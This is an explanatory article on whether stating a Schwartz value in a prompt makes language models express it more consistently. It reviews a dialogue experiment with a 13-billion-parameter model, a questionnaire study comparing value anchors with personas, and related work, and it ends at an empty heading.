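# Does naming a value in the prompt make a language model act on it more consistently?

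## Ways of putting a value into a prompt, and four meanings of "consistent"

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it receives, which is called the prompt. In a chat product, the prompt usually has two parts: a system message, which the developer writes and the user rarely sees, and the user's own question. Developers use the system message to set a tone, a role or some rules, and a few use it to set a value, so that the model favours safety or independence, for example, when it gives advice. They can change a line in the prompt from one conversation to the next, whereas changing a model's values by further training (fine-tuning) takes data and computing time, and the result stays fixed until someone trains the model again.

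How to write that line is less obvious. The developer can put in the word "security", or describe a cautious person and leave the model to infer the value. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, concluded from a test of one model that "explicitly stating the value resulted in more consistent value-aligned behaviour". Both "explicitly" and "consistent" need some care, because there are several alternatives to stating a value explicitly and "consistent" has at least four meanings in this literature.

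### Schwartz's ten values

Most of the experiments take their values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Values are broader than attitudes, which usually concern a particular object or action. Someone who values obedience, for example, may care about it at work, at school and among friends.

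Schwartz distinguishes ten such values and arranges them in a circle. The first six, in order, are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources) and security (safety and stability, for oneself and for society). Next are conformity (holding back impulses that might upset others or break their expectations) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion), which share a slice of the circle. The last two are benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (tolerance and care for all people and for nature), which is next to self-direction. Some researchers use a later version with nineteen narrower values.

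The theory predicts that neighbouring values on the circle have similar motives and that values on opposite sides conflict, because acting on one tends to frustrate the other. Security is next to power and conformity, and opposite self-direction and stimulation. A person who moves abroad for adventure, for example, gives up some safety. The theory also holds that trade-offs among all the values relevant to a choice guide action, so a person's priorities matter more than the absolute weight of any single value.

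*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) recommends measuring those priorities with a version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short portraits of people and answer "How much like you is this person?" for each, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One of the security items begins "It is important to him to live in secure surroundings" and then describes a man who avoids danger. Schwartz meant the portraits to convey a value without making values the topic, though this one nearly names the value. Versions with 21, 40 and 57 items are in use. A value's score is the average of its items, and researchers usually correct it for the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire, since some people rate everything highly.

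### One question under five prompts

Suppose a user writes: "I have a steady job. A start-up has offered me a better-paid one, but it only has money for a year. Should I take it?" Throughout this section, only the text before this question changes.

| Kind of prompt | What the model reads before the question |
|---|---|
| No value | You are having a conversation. Give a short answer. |
| Name alone | Give a short answer that fits the value "security". |
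| Name plus description | You value security. Security means safety, harmony and stability in society, in relationships and in your own life. Give a short answer. |
| Persona | You are Marta, 54. You have worked for the city water company for 26 years, keep eight months' pay in a savings account and read every contract twice. Give a short answer. |
| Example answers | Three earlier questions with their answers. A user choosing a mortgage got the advice to fix the rate, a hiker to stay on the marked route, and a man lending money to his cousin to put it in writing. |

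The first row is the unconditioned baseline. Its prompt doesn't mention values, but the answers will still express some, because a model has leanings from its training and the user's question is already about risk. The second row names a value in the strict sense, giving only the label with no explanation. The third row adds a value description. The last two rows are implicit conditioning, where the model has to infer the value from other material.

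All of these have counterparts in research, though the real prompts fit the categories less neatly. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) contains several templates for the third row. The plainest is "You value", followed by the value's name and a definition. Another asks the model whether it prioritises the value, with "Strongly agree" already filled in as the answer and the definition underneath. That template states the value through an example answer, so it also partly belongs in the last row.

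A prompt can also describe a value without naming it. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, told models to "Answer as a person that is" followed by a phrase from a different values questionnaire, such as "obeying all rules and laws" for one kind of conformity. They call this a value anchor. The model has hardly anything to infer, even though the word "conformity" never appears. An experimenter can therefore vary the description and the label separately.

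Personas leave the intended value much more open. Rozen and colleagues also had models write their own personas, including Emily, a 25-year-old marketing manager who loves her career, her friends and her family and always wants to learn something new. Her description could express achievement, benevolence or stimulation. Other prompts in the same experiment gave only an age, gender, occupation and hobby, or just a title and a surname. Even Marta, whom the table presents as a portrait of security, could also represent conformity or tradition, so a model that answered for her as a dutiful employee would not have misread the prompt.

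For the last row, the examples can be questionnaire answers instead of advice. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) gave a model a value, had it fill in the PVQ, and then used the completed questionnaire as a prompt. The paper compared this prompt with the ordinary value prompt and with the two combined.

### The fourteen conversations of 2021

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, is a well-known early example of conditioning by demonstration. The researchers wanted to make a model that had only learned to continue text behave like a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They placed fourteen invented conversations between a person and an assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's message. Two of the team had written these conversations without careful design. They describe models as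 taking on "the style and persona implicit in the prompt".

A prompt works through ordinary conditional probability. Without one, the model assigns a probability P(X) to each possible continuation X. Given some context C, it assigns P(X|C) instead, with no change to its weights. Askell and colleagues use a list of numbers to illustrate how this differs from training. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will give a high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on the same list will learn to continue counting sequences, but it won't give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text. In the same way as the list, a prompt containing fourteen courteous and candid conversations makes a fifteenth of the same sort more likely.

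The full text is public, in jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. In one conversation, a user asks whether salt matters when cooking spaghetti. The assistant eventually admits that it doesn't know whether anyone could taste the difference under a sauce, and suggests boiling two small pots to find out. In another, a user asks about the Bangladeshi election of June 1996. The assistant first recommends a search engine because its memory is hazy, then gives its best recollection when pressed and asks the user to check it. The model has to infer from exchanges like these that it should copy the assistant's candour about what it doesn't know, rather than the topics.

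However, the prompt opens with a paragraph describing an assistant that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", so this famous example of showing values also states them. The assistant doesn't turn down a dangerous request in any of the fourteen conversations, so a refusal under this prompt could come from the opening description, from the character that the dialogues build up, or from the model's earlier training. Separating the first two would take a run with the paragraph alone, a run with the dialogues alone and a run with both. *Teaching Values to Machines* uses this design with its questionnaires.

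### Better than nothing, or better than a hint

"Explicit beats nothing" compares the first two rows of the table, while "explicit beats implicit" compares the second row (or the third) with the last two. Either can be true without the other. Suppose a hundred users ask for advice, and the answer favours security 40 times under the baseline, 70 times with the name and 75 times with Marta. Naming the value then works much better than the baseline but not as well as the persona.

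Abbo and Belpaeme compared a prompt that names the value with one that mentions no value, so their evidence bears on the first claim. That claim is the easier of the two to satisfy, because the baseline prompt gives no indication of which value the experimenter will look for. It would be surprising if naming the value had no effect.

The second claim is also harder to test fairly. If the Marta prompt does worse, hints may be weak, or this one may have been badly written and suggested tradition. An experimenter can guard against a badly written hint by asking independent readers which value they see in Marta. A value's name with a two-sentence definition may also beat a surname only because it gives the model more information, which would not be evidence that explicitness itself helps.

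### Four meanings of "consistent"

Abbo and Belpaeme call behaviour more consistent when more of the responses express the value. A value detector, which is either a classifier or a second language model acting as judge, decides whether each response expresses the target value, and the share that do is the expression rate. The detector can wrongly count a response that only repeats the value's name from the prompt. For example, a model told to follow "security" might reply that security matters a great deal and then advise the user to quit their job. For this reason, the judge in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) must rate only the recommendation, actions, trade-offs and reasoning in a text, under the rule that "A concept name can never increase the score by itself."

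In a second sense, used in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), a model is consistent when its answers stay similar across paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended forms, and translations. Two phrasings of "is euthanasia morally acceptable?" should get the same answer. Asking whether euthanasia should be legal should usually get a matching answer, though not always, since a person can oppose a practice morally without wanting it banned. The paper's measure of inconsistency compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers each time. It is 0 when these never change and about 0.46 when a model flips completely between supporting and opposing.

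Repeated runs of the same prompt belong here too, because most systems choose their words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Researchers have not settled on terms for these meanings. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing LLMs*, reserve "consistency" for similar outputs from similar inputs and use "stability" for what persists after a change of temperature or further training. Sameness is not always desirable. Moore and colleagues point out that someone who uses a model to simulate a whole population wants the answers to vary.

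Rozen and colleagues use "consistent" differently, to mean that the answers given in one session could plausibly come from one person. For example, someone who rates dominance over others highly is unlikely to rate benevolence highly. To test this, they have a model fill in the whole questionnaire at once, repeat that hundreds of times, and examine which values rise and fall together across the runs. A single questionnaire can look odd or sensible, but it takes many to measure these correlations. In people, the correlations arrange the values in Schwartz's circle.

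The fourth meaning is the everyday one, that someone acts on the values they profess. Schwartz raised the concern that self-reports might be "lip-service", so he compared questionnaire scores with behaviour such as voting and the choice of a university subject. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) does the same with language models, comparing their answers to the 40-item PVQ with their decisions in concrete scenarios. A mismatch between the two is called a value-action gap.

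Under a single prompt, a model can be consistent in one of these senses but not in another. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a model answers ten questions about work, money and travel, each in two wordings, then fills in the PVQ, and finally manages a small budget through ten decisions.

| | No value | "Security" named |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that favour security | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
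| Questions with the same advice in both wordings | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| PVQ rating of security and of stimulation (6 is highest) | 4 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| Safe option chosen in the budget task | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Under the baseline, the eight cautious answers come from the same four questions in both wordings. With the value named in the prompt, five questions get cautious advice in both wordings, one gets it in neither, and four get it in only one. The expression rate has risen from 40 to 70 per cent, but the advice now depends more on the wording. In the questionnaire, the model now gives top marks to both security and stimulation, its opposite on the circle, as it would if it agreed with any portrait. Its self-reported caution has increased, but the way it allocates the money has not changed. An experimenter who recorded only the first row would report that consistency had improved,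 while one who recorded only the second would report that it had declined. The reverse pattern is just as easy to produce. A prompt that made the model tell everybody to follow their heart, regardless of the question or its wording, would score ten out of ten on the second row and zero on the first.

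## The dialogue experiment with one 13-billion-parameter model

Abbo and Belpaeme mainly wanted to develop a procedure for scoring how well a prompt steers a model towards a value. A user can revise the prompt and score it again, or have a program search for a better one. Their remark about explicitly stated values is based on a case study that demonstrates the procedure with two prompts, one model and one set of dialogues.

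### Two prompts and a thousand chats

The model is Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to its model card, Cognitive Computations' *Wizard Vicuna 13B Uncensored*, the developers trained it on example answers after removing those that contained "alignment / moralizing", so that others could add whatever alignment they wanted. Abbo and Belpaeme chose it because they thought guardrails might interfere with the steering. The model is weak by present standards. Cognitive Computations reports scores of about 48 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and under 9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The experiment ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, with replies of at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

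The thousand test dialogues come from a collection that Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) built with paid online workers for *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation*. Each worker received a sentence or two about an everyday event, imagined being the person in it, and wrote both sides of a chat with a friend, four to six turns long. In one, Tracy has just got a raise. She mentions her long hours, and the friend answers that her boss seems to have noticed. The model only has to supply the next line of such a chat, not help with a decision as it would for the user who wonders whether to leave a steady job.

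In the baseline prompt, the system message is "You are having a conversation" and the command after the dialogue is "Generate a short response." The paper's "candidate" prompt extends the system message to "You are having a conversation, your responses are based on a specific value". Its command is for a short response that "aligns with the value", and it gives the name of one of Schwartz's ten values in quotation marks, without a definition. With this prompt, the model writes ten replies to each dialogue, one for each value.

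The two prompts differ in more than the name, because only the candidate mentions values at all. A third prompt, with the longer system message but either no name or the name of an unrelated value, would have separated the effect of the name from the effect of mentioning values.

### What the detector was trained on

The value detector is a small classifier with 185 million parameters, which nharrel fine-tuned from Microsoft's language model DeBERTa v3. It takes a value's name in square brackets followed by a text, and returns a number between −1 and 1. A score of 0.5 or higher means the text supports the value, a score below −0.5 means it opposes the value, and any score in between means it is unrelated to the value.

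Its training examples come from Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *ValueNet*, who searched a database of social situations for keywords connected with each of Schwartz's values. They showed online workers a value's definition and had four of them mark each situation as positive, negative or unrelated with respect to that value. The workers agreed 64.9 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Qiu and colleagues kept only the situations on which at least three of the four agreed. The final 21,374 situations are single sentences averaging 12 tokens.

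Abbo and Belpaeme checked the detector on the part of this collection set aside for testing and got an F1 score of 0.66. F1 combines precision (how many of the detector's finds are right) with recall (how many of the real cases it finds), and 1 is perfect. The detector therefore makes many mistakes even on short sentences whose meaning most people agreed on, and a friend's reply in a chat is a different kind of text. Its accuracy also varies widely between values: 0.51 for security, 0.52 for self-direction, 0.71 for hedonism and 0.82 for conformity. But its F1 for conformity is only 0.57 when the three labels count equally, which suggests that it does well on the most common label and much less well on the others.

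### From four counts to one score

For each value, the detector judges every dialogue before and after the model's reply, and each dialogue falls into one of four groups:

| | Value detected after the reply | Value not detected after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Value detected before** | retain (R) | loss (L) |
| **Value not detected before** | gain (G) | neutral (N) |

The score for the value is then

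S = G + R − L − 0.5 N

Gains and retains receive the same score because both leave the value in place. The penalty for a neutral is half the penalty for a loss because Abbo and Belpaeme reasoned that some values don't fit naturally into some short replies. They set these weights by hand, and other users of the procedure can choose their own.

Some values are common in the dialogues from the start and others are rare, so the raw scores have different lower limits. The authors therefore rescale S to run from 0 to 1:

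normalised score = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

S_max is the score when every reply shows the value, and here S_max is 1,000. S_min is the score when every dialogue that had the value loses it and none of the others gains it.

For benevolence, the detector found the value at the end of 373 dialogues but not in the other 627. With the baseline prompt there were 261 gains, 318 retains, 55 losses and 366 neutrals, so S = 261 + 318 − 55 − 183 = 341. The worst possible score is −373 − 313.5 = −686.5, so the normalised score is (341 + 686.5) / (1,000 + 686.5) = 0.61. With "benevolence" in the prompt there were 418 gains, 361 retains, 12 losses and 209 neutrals, which raised S to 662.5 and the normalised score to 0.80.

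With the counts substituted in, the formula simplifies to (2R + 1.5G) divided by the value of that expression for a perfect result. The normalised score is thus an expression rate in which a dialogue that already showed the value counts a third more than one that didn't. The plain expression rate, (G + R) / 1,000, is easier to interpret and is close to the normalised score. For benevolence, the plain rate rises from 57.9 to 77.9 per cent.

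The detector takes two turns at a time. The "before" text is the last two turns of the written dialogue, and the "after" text is the last written turn plus the model's reply. A value can therefore be counted as lost because an earlier remark is no longer included, even if the reply contradicts nothing. Both texts include the last human turn, so some of the values credited to the model are in Tracy's words or her friend's. This applies equally to both prompts, but the rates below don't measure the model's words alone.

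### From 55 to 82 per cent

Averaged over the ten values, the normalised score rises from 0.57 to 0.83. According to the published counts, the expression rate rises from 54.6 to 81.8 per cent. The last column below shows each value's gain in score divided by the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus its baseline score.

| Value | Expression rate, baseline | Expression rate, value named | Score, baseline | Score, value named | Gain in score | Share of room gained |
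|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 53.5% | 92.5% | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 84% |
| Self-direction | 36.7% | 84.2% | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 76% |
| Security | 52.9% | 87.6% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 74% |
| Hedonism | 46.8% | 84.7% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 72% |
| Universalism | 78.9% | 92.5% | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 65% |
| Power | 61.6% | 85.6% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 63% |
| Tradition | 51.1% | 81.1% | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 62% |
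| Benevolence | 57.9% | 77.9% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 49% |
| Stimulation | 65.7% | 80.9% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 45% |
| Conformity | 41.2% | 51.4% | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 18% |

The rates rise for all ten values. With a thousand dialogues, the standard error of a difference between two such rates is about two percentage points, so even conformity's ten-point gain is too large to be explained by sampling error. The three smallest gains, for conformity, universalism and stimulation, are close enough that their order might change with another thousand dialogues.

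Naming the value accounts for only part of the increase over the original dialogues. On average, the detector finds a given value in 39.6 per cent of the endings that the workers wrote, 54.6 per cent of the baseline replies, and 81.8 per cent of the replies whose prompt names that value. Over a third of the increase therefore occurs with no value in the prompt. Abbo and Belpaeme take this as a sign that the model has leanings of its own, particularly towards universalism and stimulation. That may be right, but the rate is higher in the baseline replies for all ten values, including those that conflict in Schwartz's theory.

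The baseline prompt is the same for every value and the temperature is 0, so each dialogue should get a single baseline reply, which the detector then checks once for each of the ten values. The ten baseline rates add up to about 5.5, which is the average number of values detected per reply. The detector finds universalism in 789 of the thousand replies and power in 616, so it must find both in at least 405, though the two are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. Short friendly remarks about somebody's raise or holiday are unlikely to express both values that often, so the detector probably counts some text that is merely warm or positive as expressing a value.

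### What a generous detector does to the comparison

An unreliable detector doesn't by itself produce a difference between two prompts. Suppose it recognises a share s of the replies that really express a value, and wrongly counts a share f of those that don't. If the true expression rate is p, the measured rate is

s·p + f·(1 − p)

and a true rise from p₁ to p₂ appears as (s − f)(p₂ − p₁). Since s − f is less than 1, the errors shrink the difference. With invented figures of s = 0.8 and f = 0.3, a true rise from 40 to 80 per cent would appear as one from 50 to 70. On this reasoning the real effect of naming a value could be larger than the 27 points measured.

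The argument works only if the errors are equally common under both prompts. They may not be, because a detector can misclassify replies that merely repeat the value's name, and such replies are more likely when the name is in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues collected their situations by keyword and then had people label them positive, negative or unrelated, so the detector had some chance to learn that a keyword alone doesn't determine the label. It had much less chance to learn to recognize a value in ordinary conversation that contains none of the keywords.

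A more basic gap is that the published scores cover only the value named in each prompt. They don't show whether replies to a prompt naming "security" also scored higher on benevolence, tradition and power. If they did, the candidate prompt may simply have made the model more earnest, and a detector this lenient would have given higher scores whichever value was named. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest, as further work, scoring the existing replies for the other nine values, which would require no new replies. Until someone does this, the rise from 55 to 82 per cent shows that the replies changed in the intended direction, but not whether they also changed in others.

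In the paper's conclusion, "consistent" refers to this rise in the expression rate. The replies do become more alike in one limited respect. Replies from two randomly chosen dialogues agree on whether achievement is present about half the time under the baseline, and about 86 per cent of the time when the prompt names the value. Replies do not converge in this way for conformity, whose expression rate rises from 41 to 51 per cent. The experiment did not test the other three kinds of consistency.

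### Do action-oriented values gain more?

Abbo and Belpaeme write that universalism, achievement and security benefited more from the candidate prompt than other values did. They suggest that this "may be due to their more concrete or action-oriented nature", which would make them easier to express in a short turn. They add that conformity may have improved less because it is abstract or depends on social context.

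Their table doesn't support the first of these observations as stated. Universalism rose from 0.81 to 0.93 when the prompt named it, and that gain of 0.12 is the second smallest of the ten. The largest, 0.46, belongs to self-direction, which they don't mention here, and hedonism gained more than security. The three values they list do have the highest scores under the candidate prompt, at 0.93, 0.93 and 0.88, so the authors seem to have looked at final scores instead of gains.

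Baseline scores explain most of the differences in gain. Naming the value brought nine of the ten to between 0.80 and 0.93, although their baselines ranged from 0.39 to 0.81, so those that started lower generally gained more. Across those nine, the correlation between baseline score and gain is about −0.92, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Conformity is the exception, with the second lowest baseline and the smallest gain.

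Dividing each value's gain by the room left above its baseline is a fairer way to compare a value that started at 0.81 with one that started at 0.39. The resulting ranking fits the paper's suggestion better. Achievement comes first with 84 per cent and security third with 74, while universalism moves up to fifth with 65. Conformity is still last, far behind the rest, with 18.

Whether the order is related to action depends on which values count as action-oriented, and the paper gives no test for that. Schwartz's definitions, which Qiu and colleagues reprint, provide a rough one. He defines self-direction as "independent thought and action". He ties achievement to actively demonstrating success in concrete interaction, whereas power is more about holding a dominant position in society. Self-direction and achievement have the two largest shares, and achievement is well ahead of power. Conformity,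 which is about restraining one's actions, ranks last. These four values fit fairly well with the idea that action-oriented values have larger shares.

The values in the middle of the table are harder to explain this way. Security is a state of safety and stability and hedonism is pleasure, yet both closed over 70 per cent of their gap. Benevolence means looking after the people one is close to, which is surely something one does, but it closed only 49 per cent. The suggestion that abstract values are harder to express in a chat between friends fits the results even less well. Schwartz separates conformity from tradition by what people defer to. In conformity it is parents, teachers and bosses, whom they deal with all the time, and in tradition it is the "more abstract" customs and ideas of a religion or culture. If the suggestion were right, tradition should have gained less than conformity,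 but it closed 62 per cent of its gap while conformity closed 18 per cent.

Achievement gains a lot on either measure and conformity gains very little, so that part of the paper's observation holds. Action-orientation is one of several possible reasons for the difference, and comparing these ten values can't isolate it because they also differ in many other ways. Isolating it would take an experiment that describes the same value once in terms of actions and once in terms of principles.

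Conformity may have lagged because restraint is hard to see in a text. A reply that holds something back looks much like one that had nothing to hold back. The word "conformity" also sounds unflattering in English, while "obedience to reasonable rules" or "politeness" would not. There is slight evidence for the wording explanation, since 48 of the 249 dialogues that initially showed conformity (19 per cent) lost it when the prompt asked for it, and no other value had a loss rate above 6 per cent. The detector may also have understated the rise. If s − f for conformity were only a third, a true rise of 30 points would appear as 10.

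The counts don't show which it was, because the scoring combines replies that oppose a value with replies that ignore it. With "conformity" in the prompt, 486 replies failed to show the value. Some of them may have told the friend to stop caring what other people think, and others may have been about something else. A developer would want to know the difference, and the detector does label the two cases separately before they are scored.

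### Other models and other wordings

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, provide a useful check on these results because they steered ten newer models and measured the outcome differently. They told each model to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a described principle. A judge model then ranked each reply among reference texts of known strength to place it on a scale from −10 to 10. They chose ranking because, when several language models rated the same texts directly, the ratings disagreed on whether a text supported or opposed the value in 48 per cent of cases. Ranking reduced that to 29 per cent. This disagreement is a reason for caution about a single detector's verdict, like the one in the dialogue experiment.

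Conformity hardly moved in their experiment either, whether the prompt pushed it up or down, so the weak result for conformity is less likely to be a quirk of one classifier or one old model. Security gained 0.33 in the dialogue experiment, but the newer models already favoured it so strongly by default that it had little room to rise, and it mostly moved downwards. A ranking of values by how much they gain therefore partly reflects how strongly the model favoured each value to begin with.

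Kim and colleagues also found large differences between models. Phi-4 and Claude-4-Sonnet responded weakly to steering, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value, while Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4 responded strongly in both directions. GPT-4.1 and three others were in between. The 13-billion-parameter model could fall anywhere in that range, though it is presumably nearer the responsive end because its makers deliberately removed moralising answers from its training data. Its average rise of 27 points is no guide to what a developer would get from a current product.

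The size of the gains may also depend on the prompt's wording. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models judged how Schwartz's values bear on a scenario, under several versions of the instructions. The judgments mostly agreed across versions on whether a value was encouraged or discouraged, but differed on how strongly. If steering prompts behave the same way, a different sentence around the value's name would probably still have produced a rise, but the values might have ranked differently by size of gain. The suggestion about action-oriented values depends entirely on that ranking.

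The experiment was run only once, but at temperature 0 a second run would return much the same replies, and the thousand dialogues already average out much of the chance variation. A single run at that setting doesn't capture the variation that users meet in products with some randomness switched on. Hyland, Newsham and Prince (2026), in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, measured such variation with a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and settled on 300 runs per condition. Lowering the temperature of GPT-4o mini from 1 to 0.5 significantly changed its scores on 8 of 19 values, and replacing it with GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14. These are questionnaire answers and not chat replies, but like the results of Kim and colleagues, they suggest that the choice of model is the larger source of difference.

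Abbo and Belpaeme acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They write that their results "depend strongly on the performance of the value classifier" and call for more reliable classifiers. They list the model, the detector, its thresholds and the data next to the scores, so that others can repeat the test with different components. They state that they merge neutral and opposed replies, and note that someone else could score opposition as a value of its own, such as malevolence. They also propose replacing yes-or-no labels with numerical ones, and testing other prompt styles and longer conversations. They modestly present the experiment as a case study of a procedure, but a case study is not enough to support their sentence about "more consistent value-aligned behaviour".

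Even with these repairs, the experiment would not compare stating a value with implying one, because neither prompt implies a value without stating it. Kim and colleagues come closer to that comparison. Besides describing principles, they also tried giving the models three sample texts that express a value at the intended strength. With the samples, the ranking of the models stayed the same, but the large shifts became smaller, and values that had barely shifted with the statements shifted a little more.

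## Stating a value compared with implying it through an identity

A developer who wants cautious advice can ask for caution in the prompt, or can instead tell the model to answer as a person with a certain surname, job, nationality or life story. Rozen and colleagues compared a prompt that states a value with three that only supply an identity. They judged the prompts by whether a model's answers to a whole questionnaire could plausibly come from one person, not by how often a target value appeared.

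### Five prompts for one questionnaire

The six models were the March 2023 version of GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion. Each completed the 57-item PVQ, which has three items for each of Schwartz's nineteen narrower values, 300 times under each of five prompts at temperature 0, and again at 0.7.

The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. Each of the other four added either a value anchor (such as "living in a safe and stable society"), random demographic details including a job, a persona written by a model, such as Emily, or a title with a surname from one of five ethnic groups.

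The comparison uses the correlations between values, because none of these jobs, personas or surnames was chosen to convey a particular value that the answers could be checked for.

### From correlations to a map

For each pair of values, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two scores over the 300 questionnaires. Nineteen values make 171 pairs, which are hard to take in as a list, so psychologists map them using multidimensional scaling. This technique places each value as a point on a plane, with highly correlated values close together and negatively correlated values far apart. In data from people, the points roughly form Schwartz's circle. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) stresses how much this depends on negative correlations, which push values with opposed motives to opposite sides. If a model merely rated everything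 higher in some runs than in others, all the correlations would be positive and similar, and there would be no reason to expect a circle.

Turning or shifting such a map doesn't change its meaning. Rozen and colleagues therefore moved each model's map until it fitted the human one as closely as possible. The human map comes from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. They then calculated the distance between the two maps:

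D = Σ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of value i on the model's map, yᵢ is its position on the human map, and the sum runs over all nineteen values. A value 0.1 units from its human position adds 0.01 to D, and identical maps have a D of 0.

### A large lead in some models and none in others

The table below gives D for the value anchor and for whichever identity prompt came closest to the human map.

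| Model | Anchor, temperature 0 | Best identity, temperature 0 | Anchor, temperature 0.7 | Best identity, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.25 (persona) | 0.22 | 0.22 (persona) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.11 | 0.39 (persona) | 0.11 | 0.28 (persona) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.47 (demographic) | 0.16 | 0.47 (demographic) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.10 | 0.29 (demographic) | 0.10 | 0.22 (demographic) |
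| Gemma 2 9B | 0.10 | 0.19 (demographic) | 0.11 | 0.12 (name) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.16 | 0.23 (name) | 0.17 | 0.15 (demographic) |

The anchor brought models closer to the human map than demographic details did in ten of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. Its advantage was large for Gemini and both Llama models. For GPT-4 it was 0.02 at one temperature and zero at the other, and Gemma 2 27B came slightly closer with demographic details at temperature 0.7. Rozen and colleagues published no margins of error for these distances, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. They write that the anchor "consistently" comes closer to people, which is true of the averages but too strong for GPT-4.

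Picking the best of three identity prompts after seeing the results overstates how well identities work. The best one differed from model to model, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which to use. Averaged over all models and temperatures, D is 0.15 for the anchor, 0.36 for personas, 0.39 for names and 0.40 for demographic details. The anchor was also steadier between the two temperatures. Its distance never changed by more than 0.02, whereas Gemini's distance with demographic details went from 0.42 to 0.75.

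The basic prompt had the lowest average correlation, 0.70, but that figure means little. Without an identity or a value in the prompt, the models gave nearly the same answers every time, and correlations between scores that hardly vary are mostly noise.

The results also depend somewhat on whether the model sees the items together or separately. In the main experiment, the models saw all 57 items at once. When Rozen and colleagues gave the two Llama models one item at a time, the anchor still came closest to the human map. For the 70-billion-parameter version at temperature 0, however, the anchor's distance rose to 0.14 while the persona's fell to 0.20, which removed most of the anchor's lead.

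The prompts produce similar results on a simpler measure, which is how closely a model's ranking of values matches people's average ranking. People in most countries rank caring for those close to them near the top and dominance over others at the bottom. Many combinations of model and prompt, including several that used identities, reproduced the average ranking with a correlation above 0.8. The anchor's correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-4 with the basic prompt was an exception. It ranked obeying rules first, which people rank sixteenth, and caring for close others eighteenth, which people rank first. Giving it almost any identity corrected this.

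### How much of the circle the design supplies

To find out why the anchor works, Rozen and colleagues arranged each set of scores by distance around the circle from the anchored value, then averaged the scores at each distance. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and values on the far side of the circle lowest. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the averages roughly followed a sine wave.

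A sine wave of this kind is enough to produce the circle. Suppose that a value at angle θ, in a run whose anchor is at angle φ, gets the score

score(θ) = m(θ) + a · cos(θ − φ)

where m(θ) is the value's usual score and a is the strength of the anchor. If the runs use anchors from all round the circle in equal numbers, the correlation between two values at θ₁ and θ₂ works out as

correlation = cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

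Neighbouring values, which are about 19 degrees apart, then correlate at 0.95. Values a quarter of the circle apart correlate at 0, and opposite values correlate at −1. Points with these correlations lie exactly on a circle. Random noise in the answers weakens all the correlations by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

Part of this comes from the models, because the prompt mentions only one value and the models adjusted the other eighteen in roughly the way people's priorities correlate. If a model raised only the anchored value, every pair of values would have the same slight negative correlation, −1/18, and the values would not form a circle.

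The other part comes from the experimenters, who made the anchors cover the whole circle. Nothing ensures that surnames do the same. A correlation needs variation, and a list of 300 surnames may not vary much in values. GPT-4's answers under the name prompt at temperature 0 suggest that this list didn't. Its average scores for six values (both kinds of benevolence, both kinds of self-direction and two kinds of universalism) were all 0.66 after correction for the overall average, whereas in people they range from 0.37 to 0.79. GPT-4 had probably given nearly all of those portraits top marks, whichever surname it was given.

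A flat population like this is a failure if the aim is to simulate many different people, but it isn't evidence that any single questionnaire was incoherent. Rating both kindness and independence highly as Ms Smith is not a contradiction, and giving the same ratings as Mr Jones doesn't make it one. A fairer comparison would use nineteen written characters like the cautious Marta, one for each value. The generated personas come closest because they mention what people love and want, and with GPT-4 they did as well as the anchor. But nobody selected them to cover the circle of values either.

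### Described but not named

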